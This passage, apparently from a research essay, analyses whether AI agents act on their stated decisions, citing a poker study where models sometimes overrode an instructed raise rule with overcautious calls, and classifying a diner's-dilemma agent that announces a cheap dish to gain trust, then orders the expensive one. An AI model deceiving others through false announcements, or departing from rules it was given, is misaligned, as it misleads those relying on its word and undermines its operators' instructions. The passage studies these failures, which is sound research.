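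Most policies in social dilemmas, such as tit-for-tat and giving half, involve no chance, so a model can't fail to follow them by randomizing badly. But a model whose policy is "cooperate 70% of the time" would probably cooperate every time, even though a program it wrote could follow the rule correctly.

The better evidence on policies that involve no randomness comes from poker. In Wang (2026), *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, models wrote down their estimated chance of winning and the pot odds (the amount needed to stay in, as a share of the pot after paying it). The models then restated a rule from the prompt, wrote a labelled decision and gave their move. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call (match the current bet).

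The labelled decision almost always matched the move. The two differed in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (under a simpler prompt that also asked for a labelled decision) and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When Wang instead used a program to extract the decision from the models' ordinary prose, the mismatch rate rose to 26% for Haiku and 22% for Flash-Lite. Most of those mismatches were errors by the program, which often selected an option that the model had only mentioned in passing.

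Turning reasoning into a decision was harder. Haiku once estimated a 42% chance of winning against pot odds of 16.7%, restated the rule, which required a raise, and then called on the grounds that its hand was "marginal". Misapplying a rule in this way accounted for a third of Haiku's interpretable errors, measured against a reference strategy, and 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. Nearly all of Haiku's misapplications were too cautious, and an instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut them from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

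The rule came from the experimenter, though, and raising on every small advantage is a crude way to play poker, so Haiku may sometimes have overridden it for sensible reasons. The labelled decision and the move also appeared in the same reply, often only a few words apart. An agent has more opportunity to depart from its decision when it announces a move in one call and acts in another, after reading what everyone else announced.

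### Classifying one broken announcement

An example prompt in *When Agents Lie* includes a private plan to announce the cheap dish in the diner's dilemma to gain trust, and then order the expensive one. Suppose the agent does this after all the others have announced cheap dishes.

The agent's goal is its own payout, and the expensive dish earns it $3.80 more whatever the others order, so its policy suits its goal. Its move matches its plan, so it carried the policy out. The others' announcements gave it no reason to change anything. The agent's own announcement contradicted its plan when the agent wrote it, so the agent never meant what it announced.

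Other agents could make the same announcement and the same move for different reasons. These records are invented:

| Private plan | Others announce | Reasoning before the move | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce cheap, order expensive | All cheap | Follow the plan | Announcement never meant |
| Order cheap | Two expensive | The others aren't cooperating, so I won't either | Policy revised after new information |
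| Order cheap | All cheap | Order cheap | Policy not carried out |
| The group's total is what matters, so order expensive | All cheap | Follow the plan | Wrong policy chosen |

Like Haiku in the poker hand, the agent in the last row made a decision that doesn't follow from its reasoning. It also announced a dish it didn't plan to order, so a single mismatch between an agent's announcement and its order can have two causes.

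The second row is the hardest to be sure about, because the agent may have changed its mind or may have intended all along to order cheaply only if everyone else did. To find out which, the experimenter would have to ask the agent, before any announcements, what it would order after each possible set of announcements. This would apply the strategy method to announcements instead of moves.
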